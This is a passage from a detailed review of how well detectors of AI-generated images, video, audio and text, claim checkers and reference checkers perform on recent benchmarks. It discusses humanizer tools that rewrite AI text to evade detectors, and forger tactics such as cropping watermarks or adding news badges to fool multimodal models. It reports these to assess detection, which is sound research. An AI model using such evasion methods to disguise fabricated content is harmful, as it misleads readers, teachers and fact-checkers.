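Average accuracy fell from about 79% on generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38% on those released in 2024. For three recent generators, Midjourney v7, Firefly v4 and Flux Dev, it was 18% to 30%. Each generator's score seems to cover only that generator's images, so it measures recall on fakes, and a score below 50% does not show that the detectors are worse than a coin toss. Ren and colleagues also used the same threshold for every detector, which may explain part of the low accuracy. In several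 cases a detector had an AUROC above 80% but accuracy below 50%. A user with a few hundred recent labeled examples could recover some of that loss by adjusting the threshold.

The decline was also uneven, because a few detectors were still nearly perfect on many recent generators. Detectors seem to do worse on pictures that accompany false claims about public events. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten visual detectors, and each scored lower than its average across eight other benchmarks.

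### Recent video generators

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on videos of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, the kind of video a political forger might want. They chose 271 genuine clips and had a Gemini model describe each one. Seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 then produced 2,420 matching clips, some starting from the first frame of the genuine clip. All the clips are silent and last five seconds.

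Nine detectors had AUROCs of 76% to 94% on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of swapped and animated faces, and 44% to 70% on DF26.

The researchers also asked an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, to label clips as real or fake. They recognized 52.6% of the DF26 fakes and wrongly flagged 24.0% of the genuine clips. Their balanced accuracy was therefore about 64%, which is clearly above chance but not good enough to rely on. The paper is too pessimistic in describing the 52.6% as barely above chance and in its subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore".

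*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger benchmark called RA-Bench, which starts from 1,830 genuine clips of wars, disasters, political events and similar subjects. Nine generators produced a total of 16,056 fakes from the clips' first frames and descriptions. This copies forgers' common method of turning a real news photo into a video of something that did not happen.

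Seven conventional detectors, which output a score but no explanation, had AUROCs of 67.6% to 98.6% on earlier benchmarks. On RA-Bench, their average AUROC ranged from 43.9% to 57.3%, depending on the generator. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips, they caught an average of 3% to 8% of the fakes, about as many as random flagging would catch.

Twenty reviewers also watched the RA-Bench clips and could answer "uncertain". They correctly identified 68.6% of the clips from four open-source generators as generated, but 52.9% of those from five closed commercial ones. They called 22.8% of the genuine clips generated. The table shows both human studies on the same scale, with "uncertain" counted as not flagging the clip.

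| Clips | Fakes flagged | Genuine clips flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF++ | 74.5% | 24.5% | 75% |
| DF26, all generators | 52.6% | 24.0% | 64% |
| DF26, Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 24.0% | 76% |
| DF26, LTX 2.3 from a first frame | 25.2% | 24.0% | 51% |
| RA-Bench, open-source generators | 68.6% | 22.8% | 73% |
| RA-Bench, closed generators | 52.9% | 22.8% | 65% |
| RA-Bench, Seedance 2.0 | 40.7% | 22.8% | 59% |

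People could not distinguish the LTX clips from genuine ones, but these clips were among the easier ones for software, and three detectors scored 80% to 84% on them. People did well on Grok Imagine's clips, while eight of the nine detectors scored below 50%. Software may therefore find traces in clips that look genuine to people and miss clips that look obviously odd.

Liang and colleagues examined whether fakes that fool people also fool detectors. Five reviewers independently judged 633 of the fakes to be real. The conventional detectors were near chance on both these and comparable clips, so their performance had little room to fall. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general multimodal model, caught 34% of the 633, compared with 50% of comparable clips. It was the best of the ten general models tested, with a balanced accuracy of 63%. GPT-5.5 labeled nearly everything real and caught at most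 4.4% of the fakes.

### What sharing does to a detector

Videos on social media have usually been compressed and resized, sometimes more than once. Liang and colleagues simulated this with clips based on 150 of the real events. They re-encoded each clip, halved its width and height, cut it to eight frames per second and added a fake news badge.

The sharpest drop was among multimodal models tuned to detect generated video. Three such models were tested, two of them with two prompts each, and average recall on fakes across the five configurations fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. The models still accepted most genuine clips because they now labelled almost every clip real. The conventional detectors' average AUROC fell only from 51.4% to 47.3%, because it was already near the 50% expected from chance.

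Re-encoding alone cut the tuned models' recall to 29.9%. Recall fell to 7.9% when the re-encoded clips were also halved in size, and to 14.0% when the news badge was added instead, although the badge does not alter the scene. Some of the models had apparently learned to treat news footage as genuine, and a forger can copy a news badge in seconds.

Real sharing may alter content less than all four changes together, so 1.4% is better read as a stress-test result than as a forecast. But detectors are known to struggle with low-quality content. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites a benchmark by the identity-verification company Sumsub in which simple quality changes defeated most open-source detectors.

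### Are better generators the cause?

In theory, artifact detection will eventually fail if generated content converges on genuine content. Most of the decline in detectors' benchmark results probably has a simpler cause, although it resembles the effect of such convergence.

All nine detectors in the DF26 test were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset of altered faces. A face swap joins a new face to real footage, but a fully generated clip may have no join because software made the whole frame. A detector that has learned to look for joins would fail on generated clips even if they were full of other artifacts.

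Some scores are also too low to be the result of convergence. On clips that Liang and colleagues made from text alone with the generator Wan 2.2, the detector CNNSpot had an AUROC of 15.9%, meaning it gave the genuine clip the higher fake score about 84% of the time. Reversing its answers would raise the AUROC to 84%, though nobody would know to do this without labeled examples. By the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved, the total variation distance between the genuine and generated clips must then be at least 0.44. The clips were therefore clearly distinguishable, but the detector had learned the wrong cues. The difference may be something as simple as resolution, since the researchers kept each generator's native format.

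Skyra, a multimodal detector in the same study, caught 34% of Wan 2.2's clips when their lengths varied and 96% when they all lasted about five seconds. Skyra receives 16 frames with timestamps, and in its training data a final timestamp of exactly five seconds was correlated with whether a clip was fake. When the researchers replaced the timestamps with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, Skyra's balanced accuracy fell from 68.5% to 54.4%, so it had been relying partly on the timestamps.

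RA-Bench only partly supports the idea that realism caused the decline, because each detector is sensitive to different aspects of realism. Among clips from the same generator, Gemini's detection rate was 14.4 percentage points lower for clips at the 75th percentile of fidelity to the starting frame than for clips at the 25th. Sharper or more attractive images did not clearly fool Gemini more often, though the conventional detectors had more trouble with sharper ones. Clips with a lot of movement were easier for Gemini to catch, but movement made no difference to the conventional detectors.

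In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined why detectors score well on benchmarks. They added a linear classifier to general pretrained models that had never been trained to detect fakes. For video, they trained the classifier on genuine clips and fakes from a single generator, then tested it on 31 generators. Its average AUROC was 88.5%, compared with 89.8% for the best specialist detector. The gap was larger on Celeb-DF++, at 79.7% against 83.0%. The researchers report results from the best-scoring layer of each pretrained model, which slightly inflates the simple method's scores. Even so, complicated detectors appear to add little on these benchmarks.

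Pagon and colleagues then asked what makes a generator hard to detect. They used a pretrained model to turn each clip into a list of numbers, then measured how far a new generator's output lay from the genuine and the fake training clips. Generators closer to the training fakes were easier to detect, with rank correlations of up to 0.94 for video, 0.78 for audio and 0.73 for images. Distance from genuine content alone was a weaker predictor, though it should have been the best one if detectors failed only because fakes had become realistic. The researchers caution that these correlations do not establish a cause. But the results suggest that a high score may mostly show that the test fakes resemble the training fakes.

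Ren and colleagues go further and conclude that training data matters more than a detector's design, but their results support this only for some detectors. Three versions of the detector AIDE with the same design but different training images differed by about 50 percentage points on one hard dataset. Another detector, DRCT, showed the opposite. On one set of diffusion images, changing its training images changed accuracy by less than 4 points, while changing its pretrained network changed accuracy by 27 to 29 points. However, DRCT's two training sets came from versions 1.4 and 2.0 of the same generator, so they may have been too similar to make much difference.

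The human results are the best evidence that generators have improved. Volunteers in the DF26 study recognized 74.5% of the Celeb-DF++ fakes but only 52.6% of the newer ones. Better generators can explain much of this decline, because the volunteers had not trained on FaceForensics++. For software, outdated training data probably matters more, and new examples can fix that.

### What retraining recovers

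Chandra and colleagues retrained their nine open-source detectors on 60% of the 2024 items and tested them on the other 40%. The table shows AUROC for five of them.

| Detector | Type | Original test sets | 2024 fakes | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 (audio) | Uses a general speech model | 100% | 58% | 92% |
| GenConViT (video) | Trained classifier | 96% | 63% | 82% |
| NPR (images) | Trained classifier | 98% | 53% | 73% |
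| DistilDIRE (images) | Reconstruction | 99% | 52% | 56% |
| UFD (images) | Simple classifier on CLIP | 94% | 56% | 56% |

After retraining, audio detectors regained most of the performance they had lost, video detectors about half, and image detectors much less. The image detectors were retrained on only about 1,200 images, which probably explains part of the difference. One of them, UFD, labeled every image fake after retraining. The best retrained audio and video detectors came within about 3 percentage points of the best commercial tools in accuracy, which suggests that much of the commercial tools' lead may come from better training data.

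Retraining a detector on one generator's clips can improve its detection of clips from other generators, but the effect is unpredictable. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on one generator's clips of official statements, about 70 of them, and tested it on interviews and casual videos. Retraining on clips from HunyuanVideo 1.5 raised its AUROC from 66.5% to 96.8% on Grok Imagine 1.0 and from 76.6% to 95.6% on Google's Veo 3.1, but lowered it slightly on Kling 3.0, from 71.0% to 69.9%. The average over all generators rose from 76.0% to 82.3%. Retraining on clips from Wan 2.2 left the average almost unchanged, and retraining on clips from LTX 2.3 lowered it to 72.3%.

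Even when detectors were retrained and tested on clips from the same generator in the same mode, the AUROC was only 78% to 83%. Training on more than 70 clips might raise this, but the result might also mean that these generators leave fewer traces than older ones did.

Meta routinely retrains its detector. Yang and colleagues continuously collect posts from the company's platforms and label a post as AI-generated if its text or comments contain terms such as "Midjourney" or "AI art", or if an earlier model predicts such a term. After some cleaning with human confirmation, they had 30,000 AI posts and 170,000 others. In an internal test, the detector found 85.3% of the AI posts, and 88.6% of its flags were right. Without further training, it also scored 86.0% on Chameleon, a public set of realistic images. The best of ten earlier detectors had scored 62.6%.

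The public result is more convincing than the internal one. Labels for the internal test came from the same keyword method, so a fake that nobody had noticed counted as genuine. The detector also reads the text of a post, which may contain the words that produced the label. The internal test also probably had a much higher share of AI-generated posts than many settings do. If that share was 15%, as in the training data, the scores imply a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Where only 1% of posts are AI-generated, just 31% of the flags would be correct.

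Meta used the detector to show users less from creators who posted a lot of AI content, but exempted creators with high engagement. After six weeks, views among less active users had risen by 0.21%. This suggests users like the change, but it gives little information about how many creators Meta demoted by mistake.

None of these studies followed a retrained detector through successive generations of generators, so they don't show how many months an update remains effective. The DF26 results suggest that time is the wrong measure. Veo 3.1, Grok Imagine 1.0 and Kling 3.0 came out within two months of one another, but the same update worked on two of them and failed on the third. Meta's researchers say that their system "remains reactive to emerging generators" and may lag behind them. A forger has the best chance of evading detection by using a new generator in its first weeks.

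### Cloned voices

Audio provides the strongest evidence that detectors can keep up with generators. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports the October 2026 results of a leaderboard run by the company Podonos. The test has 4,524 short English clips, half genuine and half from about 25 current speech generators and voice-cloning systems. Podonos keeps the labels private. The leaderboard covers 28 detectors, 18 of them commercial.

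The two best systems, both from Neural Defend, made three errors each, for an accuracy of 99.93%. Thirteen systems scored at least 95%. Nine of the eleven free, downloadable systems scored only between 48% and 63%, and one of those nine labeled every clip fake. Many of the free systems were trained on a 2019 collection of older synthetic voices. One trained on a 2024 mixture scored 55.6%, which suggests that newer training data can also go out of date quickly.

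Commercial detectors made frequent errors. Hive's missed 30.5% of the fake clips, and Reality Defender's flagged 53.7% of the genuine ones as fake. At that rate, a bank that screened calls with Reality Defender's tool would wrongly flag about half of its genuine customers as synthetic voices.

There are several reasons to discount the top scores somewhat. The report's three authors work for Neural Defend, and vendors now run their own systems and send Podonos the answers. Each vendor sees its result before deciding whether to publish it, so poor results may never appear. The genuine speech came from three public collections, one of which has a single speaker. A detector could do well partly by recognizing how those collections sound, just as Skyra recognized five-second clips. The clips also average 4.8 seconds and have clean audio, while the fakes that circulated in 2024 often had background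 music or noise.

*Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that audio detectors, like video detectors, depend on the fakes they were trained on. The researchers made 12,000 clips with three new speech generators of different designs. A detector built on a speech-recognition model had particular trouble with a generator built on a language model, while another detector caught that kind of speech but struggled with a different type of generator. A detector sold by the researchers' own company, UncovAI, separated real from fake clips almost perfectly in their test.

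Fraudsters often use cloned voices over the phone, where the network removes much of the sound and compresses the rest. Podonos released versions of its clips that imitate landline, mobile and internet calls, but had published no results for them by the end of October 2026.

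## Tests on text: writing-style detectors and checks of claims and references

The best text detectors have improved over the past two years, while many image and video detectors have fallen behind new generators. This improvement is of limited use against fabricated text, because a text detector tests whether an AI produced the wording, and an AI words true and false statements in much the same way.

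### Style and truth

People's wording tends to change when they lie, and researchers had some success training classifiers to spot human-written falsehoods by style. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether this still works on machine-written text.

Grover is a model that can both write news articles and detect machine-written ones. In one test, it answered questions about CNN stories, and people labeled each answer true or false. After training on such examples, the detector distinguished true answers from false ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Part of that gain came from length, because the false answers tended to be longer. On answers of up to ten words, accuracy was 62%.

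The detector did much better at telling machine writing from human writing. It reached 83% when people had written the true answers, and 95% on New York Times articles to which a model had added one sentence. The researchers also reversed statements in Times articles by adding and deleting words like "not". With two such changes per article, the detector was right 53% of the time, because the style had barely changed.

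One volunteer who did the true-or-false task without outside help had an F1 score of 0.68. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are right, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another volunteer, who could look things up, scored 0.84. With only one person in each condition, this is weak evidence that looking things up helps, though one would expect it to.

Later work mostly supports the argument, with one complication. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that scientific papers whose wording suggested more AI use also had more invented references. Machine style can therefore be a faint clue to falsehood, but the clue weakens as ordinary writers adopt AI. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ran the commercial detector Pangram on 1,559 recent public peer reviews, and it labeled 770 of them AI-generated. If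 half of all honest reviews and 80% of dishonest ones had AI wording, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 for dishonesty.

### How text detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model reads the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability of word i. If every word had a one-in-ten chance, perplexity would be 10. Generators favor likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero uses perplexity and "burstiness", how much the predictability varies through a text.

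The weakness of this approach is that formulaic human prose is predictable too. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT existed. Four simple word-probability measures flagged 99.8% to 100% of these human-written manuscripts. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two language models, flagged almost none. The study measured only false alarms, though, so it doesn't show how well Binoculars detects machine-written text.

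Other text detectors, such as Pangram, are trained classifiers, like most image detectors. Pangram's developers search for human texts that it wrongly flags and train it further on those, which should reduce false alarms. Older classifiers were not trained this way. RoBERTa, trained on the output of the 2019 model GPT-2, flagged 93% of the manuscripts.

Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. After editing, the share of manuscripts flagged fell from 16.7% to 7.6% with the classifier MAGE but rose from 25.2% to 31.6% with Fast-DetectGPT, a word-probability method. If detectors simply penalized second-language writing, both rates should have fallen. A second-language writer's risk of being flagged therefore depends heavily on which detector a teacher or editor uses. Park and colleagues did not test commercial detectors, and one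 of the three researchers works for the editing company.

### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

Three independent tests cover the two commercial detectors that researchers examine most often. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four AI models write matching passages. Epoch AI took 495 passages by 99 established authors and had three newer models write on similar topics, from a plain prompt or to imitate a particular author. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used 642 published abstracts. They had a Gemini model polish each abstract or write a new one from the article, then ran the results through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to evade detectors.

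| Test | Text | Result | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Human | Flagged | 0% | 0.7% |
| | AI | Missed | 1–3% | 0.3–3% |
| Epoch AI | Human | Flagged | 0% | 0% |
| | AI, plain prompt | Missed | 0% | 1% |
| | AI, imitating an author | Missed | 10% | 11% |
| | AI, imitating a scientist | Missed | 25% | 24% |
| Karr and colleagues | Human, 2013–15 | Flagged | 0% | 0% |
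| | Human, polished by AI | Flagged | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| | AI, written from the article | Missed | 3% | 15–16% |
| | All AI versions, after a humanizer | Missed | 97–98% | 96% |

Both detectors are very good at recognizing plain AI text, and they rarely flag old human texts. Zero flags among 495 passages is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%. Desai and colleagues found that a newer version of Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human documents, which puts its rate below about 0.03%, and caught 97% of fully AI-written documents. At those rates, even if only one text in a hundred were AI-written, about 97% of flags would be right. One of the study's 12 authors works for Pangram, and the 9,687 documents are English texts chosen because their human authorship was not in doubt.

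Pangram flagged 14.9% of the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, with rates from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Karr and colleagues could not tell how many of these flags were false alarms, because some of the scholars may have used AI.

Jabarian and Imas found that, on passages under 50 words, Pangram flagged at most 2.5% of the human texts in any genre. It detected all of the AI texts in many categories but missed 22% of the short news items by Claude Opus 4, a figure that seems to rest on only nine items. GPTZero missed 44% of the same items.

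The two studies of humanizers disagree. After Jabarian and Imas ran AI passages through StealthGPT, Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. Karr and colleagues used Undetectable AI, and both detectors missed nearly all of the disguised abstracts. Newer humanizers may be better, or abstracts may be easier to disguise than novels and news. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the disguised abstracts kept their scientific meaning, and a garbled abstract would be of little use to someone trying to cheat.

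The high flag rates on polished abstracts count as errors only if the detectors are meant to judge whose ideas the abstracts contain. Gemini had reworded the text, so "AI wording" is a fair description. But universities often allow such help, and a student who uses it openly faces a greater risk of accusation than one who has AI write everything and then runs a humanizer. Some detectors return a "mixed" verdict for such cases, which can bring its own errors. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled pre-ChatGPT essays as "AI". When "mixed" labels were also counted, Pangram raised many more false alarms and GPTZero only slightly more. GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its lower-confidence labels.

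### Why text detectors have held up

General AI models have become good text detectors with no special training. Desai and colleagues asked 72 models released between 2024 and 2026 to judge a sample of 860 documents. Accuracy on the wording rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Prompting the models to quote evidence before giving a verdict raised accuracy.

The evidence a model gives for its verdict can be poor. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before the era of language models, though a forger can type in any date. When it used this argument on AI-worded versions of human writing, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. However, the dates rarely decided the verdict, since changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered at most four of Opus's judgments on the wording.

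Commercial generators may be easy to detect because training has given each company's models a recognizable style. Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. It mentioned mannerisms such as stacked adjectives in Gemini's stories and spaced dashes in Claude's news articles. So far these styles have not converged on ordinary human prose, so plain AI text is still a long way from the theoretical limit on detection.

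Text detectors decline in some of the same ways as image detectors. Jabarian and Imas found that RoBERTa, with its outdated training, flagged 95% of human passages as AI-written at the usual threshold. The results on imitation and humanizers are more worrying, because a person spreading fabricated text has more reason than most users to disguise its origin. A detector that catches 97% of undisguised AI text may catch few fabricated texts that have been disguised.

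### Automated claim checking

An automated claim checker splits a text into separate claims, searches for evidence about each one, and gives a verdict based on that evidence. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes one common arrangement, in which the system retrieves web documents, may write a question that each document answers, and uses the collected answers to predict the verdict.

AVeriTeC, the dataset of real fact-checks, is the main benchmark. It contains 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organizations, each with one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence (which includes cherry-picking). The systems listed in *ClaimCheck* (2025) gave the right verdict on 41.5% to 75.2% of the 500 development claims. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that seem false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would do fairly well, which makes the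 75.2% less impressive.

The 2025 AVeriTeC competition used a stricter measure, counting a correct verdict only if the system had also found evidence close enough to what human annotators had collected. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reports that the winning system scored 0.33 out of 1 and needed about 54 seconds per claim. The score probably understates the system's usefulness, because equally good evidence that differed from the annotators' could get no credit. The rules also allowed only open models, and current models would probably do better.

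The benchmark is also easier than real use in other ways. AVeriTeC supplies each claim already separated from its text, so it does not test whether a system can split an article into claims correctly. Errors also accumulate over a full article. If a checker judges about 75% of individual claims correctly and its errors are independent, it will get every claim in a ten-claim article right only about 6% of the time.

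A model may also repeat the verdict of a fact-check in its training data without evaluating any evidence. For this reason, *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) includes a test on claims from fact-checks published after GPT-4o's training data ended.

Systems do worst on claims that the evidence does not settle. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that no system in the 2025 competition scored above 0.1 on the "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" claims. A checker that cannot recognize missing evidence will give confident verdicts on uncertain claims.

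### Looking up references

Language models often invent scholarly references with plausible titles and real researchers' names. A database search can expose such a reference however well written it is, because the search checks whether the cited work exists.

Zhao and colleagues applied this idea to 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. They searched for each cited title in two large scholarly databases and matched 95.1% of the references. An AI model then removed items that were not academic works, such as news articles, and corrected badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched, which the researchers searched for in Google Scholar.

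Because some real references fail every search, Zhao and colleagues estimated invented references by measuring how far the unmatched rate had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Extending the trend to December, they estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. They also estimated that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the unmatched references remained in the published version.

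A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University reported a much lower count in a letter to *The Lancet*. The team checked 97.1 million biomedical references from 2023 to early 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The team's automated system had a precision of 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references may cite real works that the system failed to find.

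Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years. Both saw a steep rise, but they counted different things. Badalova and Mayr (2026) explain in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that Topaz's Lancet audit covered only references with a DOI or PubMed number, the codes that identify published papers. Many invented references may have no code, so the Lancet figure is close to a minimum. Zhao's estimate assumes that ordinary matching errors have stayed constant since 2022, and a rise in citations to obscure or very new work would inflate it.

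Software errors in reading files can also look like fabrication. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim by the same authors that 17% of the citations they checked could not be resolved. Their software had joined identification codes to the words that followed, dropped the spaces from titles and mistaken fragments of tables for references.

Tools that check a single paper raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 of which were invented or had serious errors.

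| Tool | Recall on bad references | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 73% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 73% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 74% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 49% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 63% |

In ordinary papers, where far fewer references are bad, nearly all of these tools' flags would be wrong. The flags are still useful because a person can settle most of them with a short search. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), conservative hand checking reduced 464 suspect references in computing-education papers to 30 that were confirmed as fabricated. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the machine learning conference ICLR ran an automatic checker in 2026, found that false alarms were common, and rejected papers only after confirming that references were fabricated. An accusation based on writing style is much harder to settle,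 because no database records who wrote a sentence.

### What each check misses

A writing-style detector flags an accurate report polished with AI and passes a false story written by a person. It is therefore most useful when the question is whether AI wrote the text, as with an exam essay or a customer review. It fails almost completely to catch genuine articles made false by inserting "not".

Claim checkers need evidence to compare a claim with. If someone writes that a warehouse caught fire twenty minutes ago, there may be no report to retrieve, and a good checker should return "not enough evidence". Current systems are especially bad at giving that answer. As with missing footage, the lack of reports becomes informative only once there has been time to report the fire.

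Looking up a reference shows whether the work exists, but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues believe that real papers cited for claims they do not make are more common than invented papers, and harder to catch. Finding these errors requires reading the source to check the claim.

The databases are also becoming less reliable. Invented references now have entries in Google Scholar because other papers have cited them. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented title that enough authors copy would pass their test.

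## Benchmark tests of plausibility and fact checks on images

No database lists real scenes the way scholarly databases list real papers, so someone checking a picture has to look for details that make no sense or compare it with outside facts. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test AI systems on both methods. Outside facts help more than examining the scene closely, but the systems often fail to find those facts or apply them to the wrong thing.

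### Listing what is wrong with a picture

*Semantic Visual Anomaly Detection and Reasoning in AI-Generated Images* (Tan, Ming and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnomReason, a benchmark for the internal plausibility check. A model sees a generated picture and lists its faults, giving each one a name, a description of what is visible, the reason it is implausible, and a realism score from 0 to 100. In one picture, a person balances two large pipes on a shoulder without holding them. This fault has a score of 15 because real pipes would compress the jacket and roll off.

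The benchmark contains about 21,500 realistic images from the generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. A program built on GPT-4o proposed about eight faults per image, and human annotators accepted or rejected each one, which left an average of 5.9. The annotators did not add faults of their own, so the answer key omits any that the program missed.

Software scores a model by how closely the wording of its answers matches the key. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.51, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.41 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.18. A small open model that Tan and colleagues trained on half the images reached 0.50. GPT-4o probably did well partly because it had proposed the answers in the key. Another model could lose marks for finding a real fault that GPT-4o had missed.

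All the images in this test are generated, so it can't show how often a model finds faults in real photographs. In a second test, Tan and colleagues mixed in real photographs and asked models whether each image was AI-generated. GPT-4o was right on 87.8% of the images, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 85.7% and GPT-5 on 75.2%. These are respectable scores, but the fakes are all from 2025 or earlier.

The researchers also counted faults in pictures that 15 generators made from the same 246 prompts. Their trained model found an average of 5.9 to 6.8 faults per picture, depending on the generator, and the GPT-4o program found 8.4 to 9.1. It seems more likely that each tool finds its usual number of faults in any picture than that the generators made about equally many common-sense errors. The training images averaged 5.9 faults, and the GPT-4o program had consistently proposed about eight per image. The counts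 are therefore poor evidence on whether plausibility checks weaken as generators improve.

### Both approaches on 600 circulated fakes

WildAIGC-Bench, which proved hard for ten visual detectors, is the best direct comparison of artifact detection with reasoning about a scene. Yu and colleagues ran 24 systems on the same 600 fakes and 638 photographs. AI models searched news sites, fact-checking sites and social media for candidate fakes. Human reviewers accepted an image only if they had evidence about that image, such as the creator's admission, the original photograph or a fact-checker's finding. The team did not use AI detectors to choose images, which avoided the problem with the audio labels in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*.

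The systems fall into three groups: visual detectors, specialist multimodal models tuned to recognize fakes, and general multimodal models such as Gemini and GPT. The general models received only the image, without web access, and had to answer "real" or "fake" with a short reason.

| Systems | Fakes caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors, average of 10 | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
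| Specialist multimodal models, average of 6 | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| General multimodal models, average of 8 | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Best visual detector (B-Free) | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% |
| Best specialist model (UniGenDet) | 45.0% | 9.6% | 67.7% |
| Best general model (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

The general models clearly outperformed the specialist models but still missed about half of the fakes. The specialist models' tuning seems to have suited them to other benchmarks, where their balanced accuracy was 10 to 23 points higher.

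A flag from Gemini is fairly strong evidence that an image is fabricated, with a likelihood ratio of about 38. If 15% of the images someone checks are fabricated, about 87% of Gemini's flags would be right, but if only 1% are, 28% would be. These estimates may be optimistic because the photographs are credited press pictures, 59% of them from the websites of two broadcasters, and blurry phone pictures might cause more false alarms.

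The models' stated reasons suggest why the general models did better. Kimi K3 flagged a fake image of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the real sign survived the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the image as real because the light, smoke and terrain fitted a real hillside fire. In a picture of a flooded Disney World, Gemini detected that the layout did not match the actual park, while GPT again judged the scene coherent.

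Kimi and Gemini ran an external fact check from memory, while GPT ran an internal plausibility check, which both pictures passed. The internal check did work on a picture of a giant sea creature with octopus arms and a whale's body, which GPT, Kimi and a third model all rejected on biological grounds. These explanations are only suggestive, because a model's stated reasons aren't always its real ones.

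### What cropping reveals

Of the 600 fakes, 126 were surrounded by other material in a post or collage. Yu and colleagues tested each of these both as posted and cropped to just the picture. Cropping raised the average recall of visual detectors by 5.0 percentage points and lowered that of general models by 12.8.

| What cropping removed | Images | Change in recall, general models | Change in recall, visual detectors |
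|---|---|---|---|
| A sign of AI generation, such as a watermark | 25 | −23.0 | +3.6 |
| Text describing the claim | 44 | −10.8 | +5.2 |
| Both | 12 | −44.8 | +5.8 |
| Neither | 35 | +1.1 | +4.6 |
| Unclear | 10 | −6.3 | +8.0 |

The general models relied on cues in the post, such as watermarks and captions. GPT rejected a picture of a train because it carried the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted it as plausible news footage once the watermark was cropped out. It also rated pictures of a cricket celebration as doubtful when the caption placed them at the 2026 final, on the grounds that those players might not have appeared together there, but accepted the same pictures without the caption.

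Spotting a visible watermark is a provenance check that a forger can defeat in seconds by cropping the image. The caption is often the false part of a post, and anyone who sees the post also sees the caption, so a test that removes it is harder than ordinary use.

The general models' lead doesn't depend on either clue. The balanced accuracies in the earlier table are for cropped images. On the 126 images alone, the general models still caught an average of 51% after cropping, compared with 27% for the visual detectors.

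### Had the models seen the fakes before?

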